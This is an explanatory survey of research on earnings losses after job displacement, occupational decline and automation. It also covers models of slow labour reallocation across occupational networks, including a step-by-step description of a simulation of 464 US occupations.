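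The standard method goes back to *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993). The study used Pennsylvania's wage records for 1974 to 1986 to follow people who had worked for the same firm for at least six years by 1980. The records don't give reasons for leaving, so the study counted people as displaced if they left a firm whose workforce had fallen at least 30% below its late-1970s peak.

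Workers who lost their jobs at the end of 1981 earned an average of $20,258 that year and $19,759 in 1986, both in 1987 dollars. The difference of about $500 a year understates their loss. Their earnings had already dropped before they left, partly because of temporary layoffs, and they would probably have got the raises that workers who kept their jobs received over the next five years. Jacobson and colleagues therefore compared how each group's earnings had changed since the years before the displaced workers' earnings began to fall.

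| | Average, 1974–79 | 1986 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced at the end of 1981 | $21,868 | $19,759 | −$2,108 |
| Kept their jobs | $24,672 | $27,767 | +$3,095 |

The loss is the difference between the two changes, $5,203 a year. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that both groups' earnings would have kept moving in parallel without the layoffs, which is plausible here because the gap between them had been fairly constant for years.

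Jacobson and colleagues pooled everyone displaced between 1980 and 1986 and found that their earnings began to slip about three years before they left, plunged when they did, and then recovered only partly. Five years after leaving, they still earned less than expected, by about 25% of their 1979 pay. The loss was 34% for people who lost their jobs in Pittsburgh in 1982, when the local economy was very weak, and 19% in Philadelphia in 1985, when it was strong.

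Only about 18% of displaced Americans at the time had been with their employer as long as these workers, who had more to lose than most. The comparison group had also kept the same employer until 1986, which no worker is guaranteed to do, so the method probably exaggerates the loss somewhat. But Jacobson and colleagues left out the quarter of long-serving leavers who never again earned a wage in Pennsylvania. Counting them as having no earnings would have raised the estimated loss by about 15 percentage points, although some had moved away or started a business.

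### When an occupation declines

Many people in a shrinking occupation never go through a mass layoff, because employers can also shrink it by hiring fewer people. Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, followed about 877,000 Swedes who were aged 25 to 36 and employed in 1985, and added up their earnings until 2013. They counted an occupation as declining if employment in the matching American occupation fell by more than 25% between 1984 and 2016. They used American data because the later Swedish statistics are too coarse to separate typists, whose jobs largely disappeared, from secretaries, whose numbers grew. About 13% of Swedish employees worked in occupations that went on to decline, including typists, machine fitters and seamstresses.

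Workers in declining occupations lost about 5% of their earnings and about six months of employment over the 28 years, compared with people of the same sex, age, education, county and 1985 earnings. When the comparison was narrowed to people who had also worked in similar occupations and industries, the losses were about 2% of earnings and two months of employment. The narrower comparison removes more hidden differences between workers, but it also removes much of the decline under study. Employment growth in declining occupations was about a third lower than elsewhere in the broad comparison, and only about a fifth lower in the narrow one.

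The losses were much larger for people who started in the lowest-paid third of their occupation. They lost 8% to 11% of their earnings and more than a year of employment. A simple model of occupational choice predicts the opposite. Suppose typists can freely become cashiers. A mediocre typist can switch for roughly the same pay, but an excellent typist is unlikely to be as good a cashier, so the best typists should lose the most. Edin and colleagues can explain their result only by assuming that switching is difficult, and more so for people who would be less good at the new job, perhaps because they take longer to find anyone willing to hire them.

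Edin and colleagues regard 2% to 5% as an upper limit on the average loss, because workers in other occupations probably gained from new technology, which widens the gap between them and workers in declining occupations. But the gap would understate the harm if typists crowded into other office jobs and held down pay there, because the comparison group would lose too. When Edin and colleagues excluded groups of related occupations in which only some had declined, the estimated loss rose slightly, to between 3% and 6%, so crowding doesn't seem to have mattered much in Sweden. It could matter more if many related occupations declined together.

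### When an employer automates

Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025), in *What happens to workers at firms that automate?*, studied Dutch firms, which report their payments to outside specialists for automation to the national statistics office. This spending pays for things like self-service checkouts and warehouse systems. Firms tend to spend in bursts, so they defined an automation event as a year in which this spending, as a share of the firm's other costs, is at least three times its usual level. According to their 2020 draft, 29% of about 35,600 firms had at least one such year between 2000 and 2016.

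Workers at firms that never automate are a poor comparison group, because employment at automating firms grows about 2 percentage points a year faster. To compare workers at similar firms, Bessen and colleagues matched people who had worked at an automating firm for at least three years with people in the same sector, on similar pay, whose employers automated five or more years later.

Over five years, the average long-serving worker lost wages equal to 9% of one year's pay. The 2020 draft estimated the loss at 10%, or about €4,000, of which benefits replaced about €600. Workers left gradually. In the fifth year, 12.5% of the long-serving workers still at automating firms left, compared with 8.8% in the comparison group.

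Bessen and colleagues attribute the lost income mainly to time without work, since they found no clear fall in daily pay among people with jobs. But the average worker spent only 13 extra days out of work over the five years, less than 4% of a year, which is too little to explain the whole loss. Some of the rest may come from a fall in daily pay too small to detect, or from wages given up by people who became self-employed.

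The 9% is an average over everyone who worked at the firm before it automated, including those who stayed. If automation pushed out one worker in ten and cost the others nothing, those who left would have lost an average of 90% of a year's pay. The share of workers who leave varies a lot between employers. *Automation Worker Dynamics in MNEs and domestic firms*, which uses a similar design, reports that automation at multinational firms led an additional 24% of existing workers to leave by the fourth year.

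Workers hired less than three years before their firm automated lost no income on average, perhaps because the firm had chosen them with the new equipment in mind. Long-serving workers also lost no income when firms bought computers. Heavy spending on new technology therefore doesn't always displace workers.

### When the old occupation requires new skills

Technology can also hurt people who lose their jobs for other reasons, if it has changed what their occupation requires. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, estimate that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss in the United States. They measure technological change by the increase, between 2007 and 2017, in the share of an occupation's online job advertisements requiring computer or software skills. They combined this measure with a national survey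 of displaced workers that records occupations and pay before and after job loss.

In a simple model of the mechanism, people who keep their jobs go on working with the old technology, while every new job in the occupation uses the new one. An architect who draws by hand may be safe for years, but if her firm closes, every vacancy for an architect may require design software. If she can use it, she gets a better-paid job as an architect; if not, she has to take lower-paid work in an occupation where her existing skills are enough.

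Suppose that displaced workers who can use the software stay in their occupation and earn 5% more in their next job, while those who can't have to switch occupation and earn 20% less. Average pay then falls if more than a fifth of them switch, because at exactly a fifth the losses (0.2 × 20%) equal the gains (0.8 × 5%). In this model, only workers who switch lose pay, and Braxton and Taska find that switchers do account for the larger losses in the most exposed occupations.

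The 45% figure depends on how well job advertisements measure technology. Employers can also ask for more skills when many people are applying, as they were after the financial crisis, which may explain some of the increase.

In their online appendix, Braxton and Taska report virtually no correlation between the rise in an occupation's software requirements and the change in its share of employment. Average pay rose faster where requirements rose more. An occupation can therefore maintain its share of employment and see average pay rise while some of its workers suffer large losses. *Technology and Labor Displacement*, by Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, found a similar pattern by matching the text of patents to the tasks in different jobs. Technology that complements workers was associated with higher employment in the occupation, but with lower earnings growth for people already in it,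 mainly the older or highly paid. Labour-saving technology was associated with lower earnings for all existing workers.

### Why the estimates differ

These researchers measured the effects of different events over different periods. The table puts three of the estimates in the same unit, the worker's annual pay before the event.

| Study | What happened to the workers | Comparison group | Total loss | Loss per year |
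|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobson and colleagues | They left a firm that was shrinking fast | Workers who stayed with one employer | About 2 years' pay over 9 years | About 23% |
| Edin and colleagues | Their occupation later declined | Similar workers in other occupations | 1 to 2.2 years' pay over 28 years | 4% to 8% |
| Bessen and colleagues | Their employer automated | Similar workers at firms that automated later | 0.09 years' pay over 5 years | About 2% |

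(The Swedish losses look larger here than as a share of earnings because the workers were young in 1985 and their pay later rose.)

Everyone in the Pennsylvania group had lost a long-held job. Most of the Dutch workers kept theirs, and many of the Swedes had years to find other work. By 2013 only 29% of the whole Swedish sample still worked in their 1985 occupation, and people in declining occupations were 5 to 11 percentage points less likely to stay than comparable workers. The small average losses in Sweden and the Netherlands are therefore compatible with very large losses for the minority who are dismissed.

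The comparison group matters too, though apparently less. When Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers only with people who kept their jobs at the same struggling firms, the estimated loss was about a fifth smaller, because those who stayed had also lost some income.

Braxton and Taska's 45% doesn't belong in the table because it is a share of a loss. Multiplying it by the 25% loss from Pennsylvania also wouldn't show that technology costs displaced workers 11% of their pay, because the 45% comes from a later period and a broader group of workers. Many of the Pennsylvanians were long-serving factory workers in the early 1980s.

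The Swedish figures are probably the best guide to what happens when employers shrink an occupation slowly, through retirements and reduced hiring. If employers dismiss people instead, the Pennsylvania figures are more relevant. Edin and colleagues warn that faster technological change could cause larger losses than they found. Swedish institutions may also have limited the losses, since unions there have generally accepted new technology and the state spends heavily on retraining. However, a noisier analysis of American data also found modest average losses.

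### Lost time, lower pay and early exit

In Pennsylvania, time without work accounted for at most a quarter of what displaced workers would lose by age 65 if their earnings never recovered. Nearly all of those in the sample had found stable jobs within 18 months. In Sweden, people in declining occupations lost 1% to 2% of their employment but 2% to 5% of their earnings, so lost time probably explains at most half of the lost earnings. Registered unemployment made up about a third of that lost time and state retraining just under a tenth. Edin and colleagues could not trace the rest, which may include private courses, unregistered job search and time outside the labour force.

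Lower pay in the next job accounts for most of the long-term loss after a layoff. Pennsylvania's records don't include working hours, so researchers can't use them to tell whether people earned less per hour or worked fewer hours. Washington state's records do include hours, and *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* reports that for people displaced there during the Great Recession, the main cause was a drop in hourly wages that reversed only slowly. The loss of an unusually generous employer explains only 17% of the loss in earnings, and 70% of these workers moved to firms that paid at least as generously as their old one.

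Changing to a very different line of work seems to make the loss worse. Displaced factory workers in Pennsylvania who left manufacturing were earning 38% less than expected after five years, compared with 17% less for those who found a job in the same narrow industry. Some of that difference may be because people who could find factory work took it, and the others had to go elsewhere. But even the workers who stayed in their industry lost earnings, so changing occupation or industry can't be the whole explanation.

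Unemployment benefits do not compensate for lower pay in a new job, because they stop when the worker starts it. Only a little over 40% of the displaced Pennsylvanians received any benefits around the time they left their jobs. Jacobson and colleagues suggested instead paying workers part of the difference between their old and new earnings. This would give the most help to those who had lost the most and still leave them a reason to take a job.

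Losses from leaving the labour force are the hardest to measure because people who stop working disappear from wage records. The quarter of leavers missing from the Pennsylvania estimates must include some who never worked again. In the Netherlands, automation raised the share of long-serving workers in early retirement by 0.3 percentage points after five years, from a base of about 1.7%. Among Swedes aged 37 to 48 in 1985, those in declining occupations lost four to eight months of employment, about half of it from retiring slightly earlier. These average effects are small compared with those on older telephone operators whose cities switched to dial service.

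Artificial intelligence may be starting to have a similar effect. The Next Web's *AI is ending older workers’ careers early* describes an early analysis that found older people in occupations exposed to AI have become more likely to stop working. The effect is modest, and cuts to government research may have inflated it. Older programmers still leave work less often than older painters, whose job is physically harder and worse paid.

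## Why workers move slowly between occupations

Displaced workers would lose far less if they could move straight into a growing occupation at similar pay. Traiberman notes in *Spotlight Research Faculty* that the pay gaps between occupations are large. Something must be holding workers back, because if otherwise identical workers could change occupations freely, they would leave the worse-paid ones until wages evened out.

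### Skills, training, search and distance

The biggest obstacle to changing occupations is probably that skills don't fully transfer. *How General is Human Capital?* (Gathmann and Schönberg, 2008) uses a survey of German employees to describe 64 occupations by the share of workers who perform each of 19 tasks, such as repairing, teaching or selling. It counts two occupations as closer the more their tasks overlap. Bakers and cooks are close, while bankers and unskilled construction workers are the furthest apart.

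Gathmann and Schönberg followed the careers of West German men from 1975 to 2001. Those who changed occupation moved to similar ones much more often than if they had moved at random, and the more experience they had, the more similar the new occupation was to the old one. A university graduate displaced after ten years in an occupation loses an estimated 12.3% of his wage if he finds work in a similar one, and 30.1% if he has to move to a very different one.

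Researchers have concluded that skills are more portable than economists had thought, because experience keeps some of its value in related occupations. This portability helps displaced workers less when automation reduces demand for labor in related occupations at the same time, because those are the occupations where their experience would be worth most.

In *Occupations and Import Competition*, Traiberman (2019) estimated how Danish workers choose occupations and found that ignoring the skills they lose when they switch makes the other costs of switching look three times too large. Without skill loss, a model can only explain why people don't take better-paid work if those other costs are very high. Occupations account for 57% of the differences in how workers fared, and sectors for only 16%. A bookkeeper who moves from a steelworks to a hospital therefore has an easier time than one who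 stays at the steelworks and becomes a welder.

Some workers can switch occupations more easily than others. In *Worker specialization and the consequences of occupational decline*, Ek (2025) found that generalists were the most likely to leave routine work, and that their wages later grew about as fast as those of similar workers who had started outside routine work. Specialists in routine work mostly stayed, and their wages grew more slowly.

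Retraining can make up for missing skills, but it is expensive. Suppose a course costs a worker two years' pay in lost earnings and then raises her pay by 15%. Before counting fees, she needs more than 13 years of work afterwards to break even, so the course may be worthwhile at 30 but rarely at 55.

Searching for work also takes time, and the fastest way to find a job may lead to a worse one. After mass layoffs in Brazil, personal contacts helped manual workers find jobs but made them less likely to stay in their old occupation, according to *Social Networks and Labor Market Outcomes* (2025). Changing occupation tended to mean lower pay.

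Distance from vacancies seems to be only a small barrier for most job seekers. In *Mismatch Unemployment and the Geography of Job Search*, Marinescu and Rathelot (2016) found that American job seekers were 35% less likely to apply for a job ten miles away. Yet in their model, relocating job seekers to minimize unemployment would reduce it by only 5.3%, because most already live near enough vacancies. This is a national average, and I expect distance to matter more in a town that depends on one shrinking occupation.

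Someone with a steady job also has little reason to take on these costs. Many people consider a new occupation only after losing their job, which slows reallocation more than one might guess.

### Three occupations in a line

*The Network Origin of Slow Labor Reallocation* (Bocquet, 2024) starts with a model of three occupations in a line, with cashiers at one end, robot maintenance technicians at the other, and logistics technicians in between. An unemployed cashier can find work as a cashier or a logistics technician, but can't move directly into robot maintenance. Logistics is a bridge occupation because it connects occupations that otherwise have no link.

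In a simple model of the labor market, only unemployed people look for work, and they search at random among the occupations open to them. A fixed share s of employed workers lose their jobs each quarter. When a new technology makes cashiers less productive and maintenance technicians more productive, employers adjust their vacancies immediately, so any delay comes from the time workers take to move.

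Let p be the rate at which an unemployed person finds work in either end occupation, and b the rate in the bridge occupation. Spells of unemployment are short compared with a typical job, so we can ignore their length. Suppose there are D too many cashiers and D too few maintenance technicians.

1. Each quarter, sD of the surplus cashiers lose their jobs.
2. A share p/(p + b) of them become cashiers again, and b/(p + b) move to the bridge.
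3. The shortage at the other end shrinks at the same rate, because an occupation with too few workers also has fewer people leaving it for the bridge.

The imbalance therefore shrinks at a rate of s × b/(p + b) a quarter. Bocquet defines reallocation time T as the inverse of this rate:

T = (1 + p/b) / s

If the technology instead hurts the bridge occupation and helps the occupations at both ends, nobody has to move more than one step, and T is roughly 1/s. With 2.5% of workers losing their jobs each quarter, that is 40 quarters, or ten years, which is also the average length of a job in the model. Unemployment can settle within months because unemployed people find work quickly, but the mix of occupations can't change much faster than people lose their jobs.

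T is the time it takes to close about 63% of the gap. When T is 40 quarters, closing half the gap takes 28 quarters and closing 95% takes 120 quarters, or 30 years.

A shock to the two ends takes longer, and how much longer depends on hiring in the bridge:

| Job-finding rate in the bridge, compared with the ends | Reallocation time |
|---|---|
| Twice as high | 60 quarters |
| The same | 80 quarters |
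| Half as high | 120 quarters |
| A tenth as high | 440 quarters |

If logistics firms stop hiring, cashiers can't reach robot maintenance however many vacancies there are.

### The French network

To see what the real network looks like, Bocquet used a database in which French human resources experts list the moves that are feasible from each of about 500 occupations. The average occupation has links to only seven others. Most links are within clusters of similar occupations, and a few bridges, such as logistics technicians, secretaries and business consultants, connect the clusters. (The network of del Rio-Chanona and colleagues relies on recorded moves between occupations instead of expert opinion.)

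Experts' judgments of how closely occupations are linked seem to be accurate. In French employment records for men aged 25 to 55, unemployed workers who changed occupation were about 95% less likely to enter one with no link to their old occupation than one with a close link.

Men who passed through a bridge occupation between 2013 and 2019 saw their wages grow by 8 percentage points more than other men from the same starting occupations. But this group includes only men who changed occupation at least twice, so they may have been more mobile or ambitious to begin with. Their advantage was about 5 points over other men who had also moved at least twice. Bocquet acknowledges that these are correlations.

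### Robots in the full model

Bocquet's full model has about 200 occupations. Workers can search while employed, direct their applications towards jobs that promise more, and bargain over wages. Robots arrive as a single permanent shock that raises overall productivity by about 1%. The losers include construction operators and unskilled industrial workers, and the winners include interpreters, journalists and telemarketers. (Language models have since made telemarketing a poor destination.)

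The simulated workforce has a reallocation time of about 39 quarters. A typical occupation takes 25 to 40 quarters, but a minority, including retail assistants, security guards and skilled warehouse workers, take more than 80. These occupations are near the centre of the network of occupations, and people keep passing through them until the rest of the workforce has settled. Total unemployment, meanwhile, falls and adjusts quickly.

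In Bocquet's model, slow reallocation reduces the welfare gains from robots by about 40%, compared with a world in which workers move immediately. Welfare is mainly the discounted value of output, net of hiring costs. Caliendo and colleagues had estimated that slow reallocation reduced the United States' welfare gains from Chinese imports by only 3.5%. Bocquet attributes part of the difference to unemployment, since his model includes the output lost while people wait for a job.

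The 40% also depends on how heavily the model discounts the future. In the three-occupation version, the share of the gains lost after a shock to the two ends is T/(T + 1/r), where r is the discount rate. Bocquet sets r at 3% a quarter, or about 12% a year, which is high for a social welfare calculation. With T at 40 quarters, the loss is 55%, but it would be 29% if r were 1% a quarter.

Other simulations suggest that mobility matters, though not equally in every country. *Structural economic change under the digital transformation* (2026) estimates the surplus of workers who would be left in industries that need fewer of them. In the United States, the surplus is about 0.5% to 0.7% of employment when workers move slowly and close to zero when they move quickly. In India, a noticeable surplus remains even when workers move quickly.

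Bocquet also simulated permanent employment subsidies worth 5% of a worker's output:

| Subsidized occupations | Change in reallocation time |
|---|---|
| Bridge | −2.28% |
| Growing | −0.73% |
| Declining | +0.82% |

Subsidizing growing occupations raises their wages, but most displaced workers still lack the skills to enter them. Subsidizing bridge occupations puts growing occupations within reach of more workers. Bocquet concludes that targeting bridge occupations can significantly speed up reallocation. It is three times as effective as targeting growing occupations, but it shortens the 39-quarter reallocation by less than three months.

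Governments would also need to choose the right occupations to subsidize. Knicker, Naumann-Woleske and Benzaquen (2024), in *Bottlenecks in Occupational Transitions*, looked for the French occupations that slow the reallocation of workers. A version of the paper, *The structure of occupational mobility in France*, describes them as easy to enter from many occupations but with few ways out. A subsidy that draws people into one of these could leave them stuck there.

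### Is it really ten years?

The 40-quarter figure depends heavily on how often people lose their jobs. Shimer's estimate for the United States, 3.5% a month, would reduce 1/s to under ten quarters. That is probably too short, because some people lose short-term jobs repeatedly while others keep the same job for decades. Still, there is no reason to expect the French figure to hold in every country.

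The close match between the simple model and the full one is also less impressive than it looks. Bocquet finds that the occupations robots help and those they hurt are at opposite ends of the network. For that kind of shock, the simple formula gives 80 quarters, not 40, if job-finding rates are equal. He suggests that the larger network in the full model slows workers down, but on-the-job moves and better-directed search offset this by speeding them up.

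This fits poorly with his footnote arguing that on-the-job search would barely change the simple result because direct moves between occupations are rare. They are not always rare. In Gathmann and Schönberg's sample, 19% of low-skilled men and 11% of high-skilled men changed occupation each year, mostly early in their careers, and about a tenth of the moves took place within a firm. German manufacturers also moved many workers to new occupations when they installed robots. However, many moves cancel out, as when a driver and a warehouse keeper switch occupations, so frequent switching doesn't guarantee fast reallocation.

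A more serious omission is that nobody in the model retires or enters the workforce. Bocquet justifies this by saying that generations change much more slowly than the process he studies, but a large part of the workforce turns over in ten or twenty years. If 3% of workers retire each year and new entrants choose occupations in line with the new demand, the 80 quarters in the simple model fall to 50, and the 40 quarters to 31.

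Bocquet's estimate of a decade is plausible, but it could be too short or too long. He calls it a lower bound because workers in the model learn new jobs instantly and employers post vacancies without delay, which makes reallocation too fast. But the model also leaves out new entrants and assumes that automation causes no extra layoffs, both of which make reallocation too slow.

### Stepping-stone jobs and missing skills

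Employers may also create fewer jobs when skills are scarce. This can't happen in Bocquet's model, because newcomers are immediately as productive as experienced workers. In Pascual Restrepo's *Skill mismatch and structural unemployment*, reduced job creation is the main reason adjustment is slow.

Suppose it costs an employer $500 to assess each applicant for a new kind of job. A hire costs $1,000 on average if half the applicants have the necessary skills, but $5,000 if only a tenth do. At the higher cost, the employer will probably advertise fewer jobs. That hurts even the applicants who already have the skills and gives everyone else less reason to learn them, so the shortage persists. In his thesis, *Technology and labor markets*, Restrepo Mesa (2016) argues that the adjustment can be inefficient as well as slow.

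Stepping-stone jobs, which displaced workers can already do, can prepare them for newer jobs. Bocquet's bridges play a similar role, but in his model they give access to other occupations rather than teaching skills over time.

Automation can eliminate occupations that workers pass through on the way to better jobs. In a dissertation, Kashkarov models American careers using job advertisements from 1940 to 2000 and survey data on workers, and concludes that the loss of some routine occupations can reduce younger generations' chances of moving up. Counting the jobs lost in those occupations would miss this effect, because it falls on people who might have passed through them years later.

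Common measures of mismatch can also miss people who lack the right skills, because they compare the industries where people look for work with the industries that have vacancies. In a simulation in *Skill biased reallocation*, unskilled workers look for work in the growing industry but can't do the jobs on offer. A standard measure attributes only 1% of the peak in unemployment to mismatch, even though missing skills are the cause.

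### Why recessions matter

Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu argue that routine jobs in the United States disappear mostly in recessions and don't come back in the recoveries that follow. On this view, a slow change in technology can cause sudden job losses, and many people have to change occupation just when few employers are hiring.

The timing alone doesn't prove that technology is responsible. Many routine jobs are in manufacturing and construction, which lose workers in most recessions with or without automation. Restrepo's evidence partly avoids this objection because it concerns routine office and sales jobs outside manufacturing. Their decline sped up during the Great Recession, and places that depended more on them had worse outcomes. He concludes that missing skills contributed to the long rise in unemployment but did more damage where demand for goods and services was weak, so the two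 explanations are hard to separate.

In *Secular Labor Reallocation and Business Cycles*, Chodorow-Reich and Wieland found that, between 1980 and 2014, American areas where more work had to shift between industries had worse employment in national recessions but not in expansions. They predicted how much work would have to shift from each area's mix of industries and the growth of those industries elsewhere in the country.

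Their model reproduces this pattern only if both workers have trouble changing industry and employers are reluctant to cut wages. The study concerns industries, and a bookkeeper can change industry without changing occupation, so the effect of shifts between occupations could be larger or smaller.

Under Bocquet's formula, a recession might not speed up reallocation even though more people lose their jobs. Doubling the separation rate to 5% a quarter would cut the adjustment time after a shock to the two ends from 80 quarters to 40. But if hiring in the bridge also fell to a third of the rate at the ends, adjustment would again take 80 quarters, because people looking for a new occupation would find it harder to reach one.

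Some workers will take jobs that don't suit their skills, which can be better for them and for the economy than waiting for a better match. In a model of the Great Recession, Zago (2023) estimates that only about a quarter of such mismatches were efficient, because they limited unemployment.

### The China shock

The growth of Chinese exports is another test of how quickly workers adjust because imports, like automation, reduce demand for particular kinds of work. Autor and colleagues found that American workers who lost their jobs to Chinese competition mostly stayed in manufacturing, where import competition hit them again (described in Utar 2018, *You are needed but not your skills*).

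Utar's evidence from Denmark suggests that barriers to leaving manufacturing do not explain slow adjustment. Workers there could suffer long-run earnings losses however easy it was to change sector. Keller and Utar, in *International Trade and Job Polarization*, followed virtually all Danish workers from 1999 to 2009 and found that the effects of import competition depended on workers' education and tasks. Among workers with mid-level wages, the highly educated moved into high-wage jobs after import competition increased, while the less educated moved into low-wage ones.

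## The occupational network model, step by step

The model of del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tracks how many people work in each of 464 American occupations, how many unemployed people last worked in it, and how many vacancies it has. The simulation updates these numbers in steps of 6.75 weeks. Unlike in Bocquet's model, where automation caused no extra layoffs, employers dismiss people when they want fewer of them, which makes this model better suited to studying fast automation. But it leaves out wages and on-the-job search, and it assumes that nobody enters or leaves the labour force and that everyone will take a job anywhere in the country.

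### The network

In an occupational mobility network, each node is an occupation and each link gives the likelihood of moving from one occupation to another. *Automation and occupational mobility* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the article that describes the method in more detail, builds its network from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households. The researchers counted the people who moved from each occupation i to each other occupation j between January 2010 and January 2017, and divided by everyone who left i for another occupation. The result, Pᵢⱼ, is the chance that someone who leaves i for another occupation goes to j. If 300 clerks changed occupation and 200 of them became shop assistants, P from clerk to shop assistant is two-thirds.

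Many people who change jobs stay in the same occupation, so each node also has a link to itself, called a self-loop. Its strength, r, is 0.55 for every occupation. The links to other occupations share the remaining 0.45:

Aᵢᵢ = r, and Aᵢⱼ = (1 − r)Pᵢⱼ when i and j differ.

These link strengths stay fixed throughout a simulation, and no occupation appears or disappears.

The links seem to reflect what people do at work. *What you do at work matters* (Mealy, del Rio-Chanona and Farmer, 2020) finds that people are significantly more likely to move between occupations that share work activities. This makes the moves of 2010–2017 a more reasonable guide to which moves are feasible later, at least while the activities don't change much.

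### The balance equations

Call the numbers of employed people, unemployed people and vacancies in occupation i eᵢ, uᵢ and vᵢ. Let fᵢⱼ be the number of unemployed people from i whom employers hire into j during a step. Then

- new eᵢ = eᵢ − separations in i + Σⱼ fⱼᵢ
- new uᵢ = uᵢ + separations in i − Σⱼ fᵢⱼ
- new vᵢ = vᵢ + openings in i − Σⱼ fⱼᵢ

In fᵢⱼ, the first subscript is the worker's previous occupation and the second is the new one, so Σⱼ fⱼᵢ counts everyone hired into i, and Σⱼ fᵢⱼ counts everyone from i who finds work in any occupation. When an unemployed clerk is hired as a care worker, unemployment falls among clerks and employment rises among care workers. Until then, she counts as an unemployed clerk, even if she applies only for care work.

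What remains is to specify the separations, the openings and the hires.

### How employers shed workers and open vacancies

In each step, every worker has a 1.6% probability (δᵤ) of losing or leaving her job at random, whatever her occupation. Employers also open vacancies at random, at a rate (δᵥ) of 1.2% of their workforce. These random separations and vacancies represent ordinary turnover unrelated to automation.

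Employers also correct the size of the occupation. Realised demand, dᵢ, is the number of jobs that exist, filled or vacant, so dᵢ = eᵢ + vᵢ. The target demand, dᵢ†, is the number employers want. If there are too many jobs, each worker faces an additional probability of separation:

αᵤ = γ(dᵢ − dᵢ†) / eᵢ

If there are too few, employers open additional vacancies, with a probability per existing worker of

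αᵥ = γ(dᵢ† − dᵢ) / eᵢ

Whichever of the two would be negative is set to zero. The speed of adjustment, γ, is 0.16 per step. If a very large shock pushes α above 1, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues set it to 1.

A worker's total probability of separation is δᵤ + αᵤ − δᵤαᵤ. The last term avoids double-counting a worker who would have lost her job for both reasons. The probability of an opening has the same form. The simulation then draws the numbers of separations and openings from binomial distributions, which amounts to tossing a weighted coin once for each worker.

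In an occupation with 1,000 workers and 20 vacancies, realised demand is 1,020. If the target is 920, αᵤ is 0.16 × 100 / 1,000, or 1.6%, and about 32 people lose their jobs in the next step instead of the usual 16. Employers still open 12 vacancies at random, so realised demand falls by about 20. If the target is 1,120, the usual 16 people lose their jobs, employers open about 28 vacancies, and realised demand rises by 12.

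A hire turns a vacancy into a filled job, so it doesn't change realised demand, which counts both. An occupation can therefore have as many jobs as employers want while many of them are vacant. If target demand stays constant, employers' corrections close half of any gap between realised and target demand in about 27 weeks. Employers in this model change the number of jobs quickly, and most of the delay comes from filling them.

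The rules also allow an occupation to shrink without extra dismissals. Random separations exceed random openings by 0.4% of employment per step, or about 3% a year. If the target falls more slowly than that, employers only have to open fewer vacancies, much like the German manufacturers who hired fewer newcomers. If the target falls faster, αᵤ becomes positive and employers start to dismiss extra workers. They never withdraw an advertised vacancy, which is a little odd for an occupation in steep decline.

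### Who applies where

Every unemployed person sends exactly one application per step. The probability that someone from i applies for a job in j depends on the number of vacancies in j and the strength of the link:

qᵢⱼ = vⱼAᵢⱼ / Σₖ vₖAᵢₖ

The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an unemployed clerk can look for work as a clerk (link strength 0.55), a shop assistant (0.30) or a care worker (0.15). There are 10 vacancies for clerks, 30 in shops and 50 in care. Multiplying each link strength by the number of vacancies gives 5.5, 9 and 7.5, a total of 22, so she applies for clerical work with probability 25%, shop work with 41% and care work with 34%. If all three occupations had the same number of vacancies, the probabilities would be 55%, 30% and 15%. Workers therefore respond to falling demand in their own occupation, but they follow a fixed rule and don't consider pay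 or who else is applying.

Observed moves stand in for preferences because the survey records where people went, not where they applied. Those moves already depended on where there were vacancies between 2010 and 2017, so multiplying by current vacancies partly counts the influence of vacancies twice. The distortion seems small overall, since del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and observed moves.

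### Who gets hired

Each vacancy that receives at least one application goes to one applicant, picked at random. A former clerk has no advantage over a former shop assistant when both apply for the same clerical job. Vacancies without applicants stay open.

To find the expected number of hires, suppose s people apply for v similar vacancies. Each applicant picks a given vacancy with probability 1/v and misses it with probability 1 − 1/v. All s of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/v)^s, which is close to exp(−s/v) when v is large. Every other vacancy leads to a hire, so

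expected hires = v(1 − exp(−s/v))

With 100 applicants and 50 vacancies, spread evenly, this gives 50(1 − exp(−2)), or about 43 hires. The other seven or so vacancies stay open, even though there are two applicants for each vacancy, because applicants don't coordinate and some vacancies get four applications while others get none.

If the 50 vacancies are now split into two equal groups, and 90 people apply to the first and 10 to the second, employers fill nearly all 25 vacancies in the first group but only about 8 in the second. About 33 people find work in total. An applicant's chance of being hired is 27% in the first group and 82% in the second.

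National totals are the same in both cases, 100 job seekers and 50 vacancies, so a standard matching function applied to them would predict the same number of hires. The ten lost hires are mismatch, which arises because each extra applicant adds fewer hires than the one before. One more applicant adds exp(−s/v) hires, which is 0.03 in the crowded half and 0.67 in the quiet one, so moving one person from the crowded half to the quiet one would add 0.64 of a hire on average. In the model, people can't cross if the network has no link, or only a weak one, between the two halves.

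To get the flow between two particular occupations, let sⱼ be the total number of applications to j from everywhere, that is, Σᵢ uᵢqᵢⱼ. Each has the same chance of success, so

fᵢⱼ = uᵢqᵢⱼ × vⱼ(1 − exp(−sⱼ/vⱼ)) / sⱼ

This replaces the single national matching function with one for every pair of occupations.

### One step of the simulation

The order of events within a step affects the results, so a program should do the following:

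1. Compute each occupation's realised demand and compare it with the target.
2. Draw the separations and the new openings.
3. Let everyone who was already unemployed at the start of the step apply to one vacancy that was already open.
4. Pick one applicant at random for each vacancy that has any.
5. Update employment, unemployment and vacancies.

People who have just lost their jobs start applying in the next step, when new vacancies also start receiving applications. Nobody can therefore lose a job and find another within the same 6.75-week step.

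In the simulation, openings depend on the number of people employed, so an occupation that by chance ended up with no workers and no vacancies could never recover. To prevent this, the program always opens a vacancy in such an occupation if employers still want workers there. This rule is hardly ever needed in a large population.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues have published their code, in Python and Julia, along with the network and the 2016 employment figures.

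### Replacing the workers with averages

Simulating every member of the American labour force, about 150 million people, takes a lot of computing time. But with so many people, random differences nearly cancel out. If 100,000 people each have a 1.6% chance of losing their job, the number who lose it will almost always be within 5% of 1,600. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues therefore also solve the model with expected values in place of random draws. That leaves 3 × 464 = 1,392 equations, which a computer can work through one step at a time.

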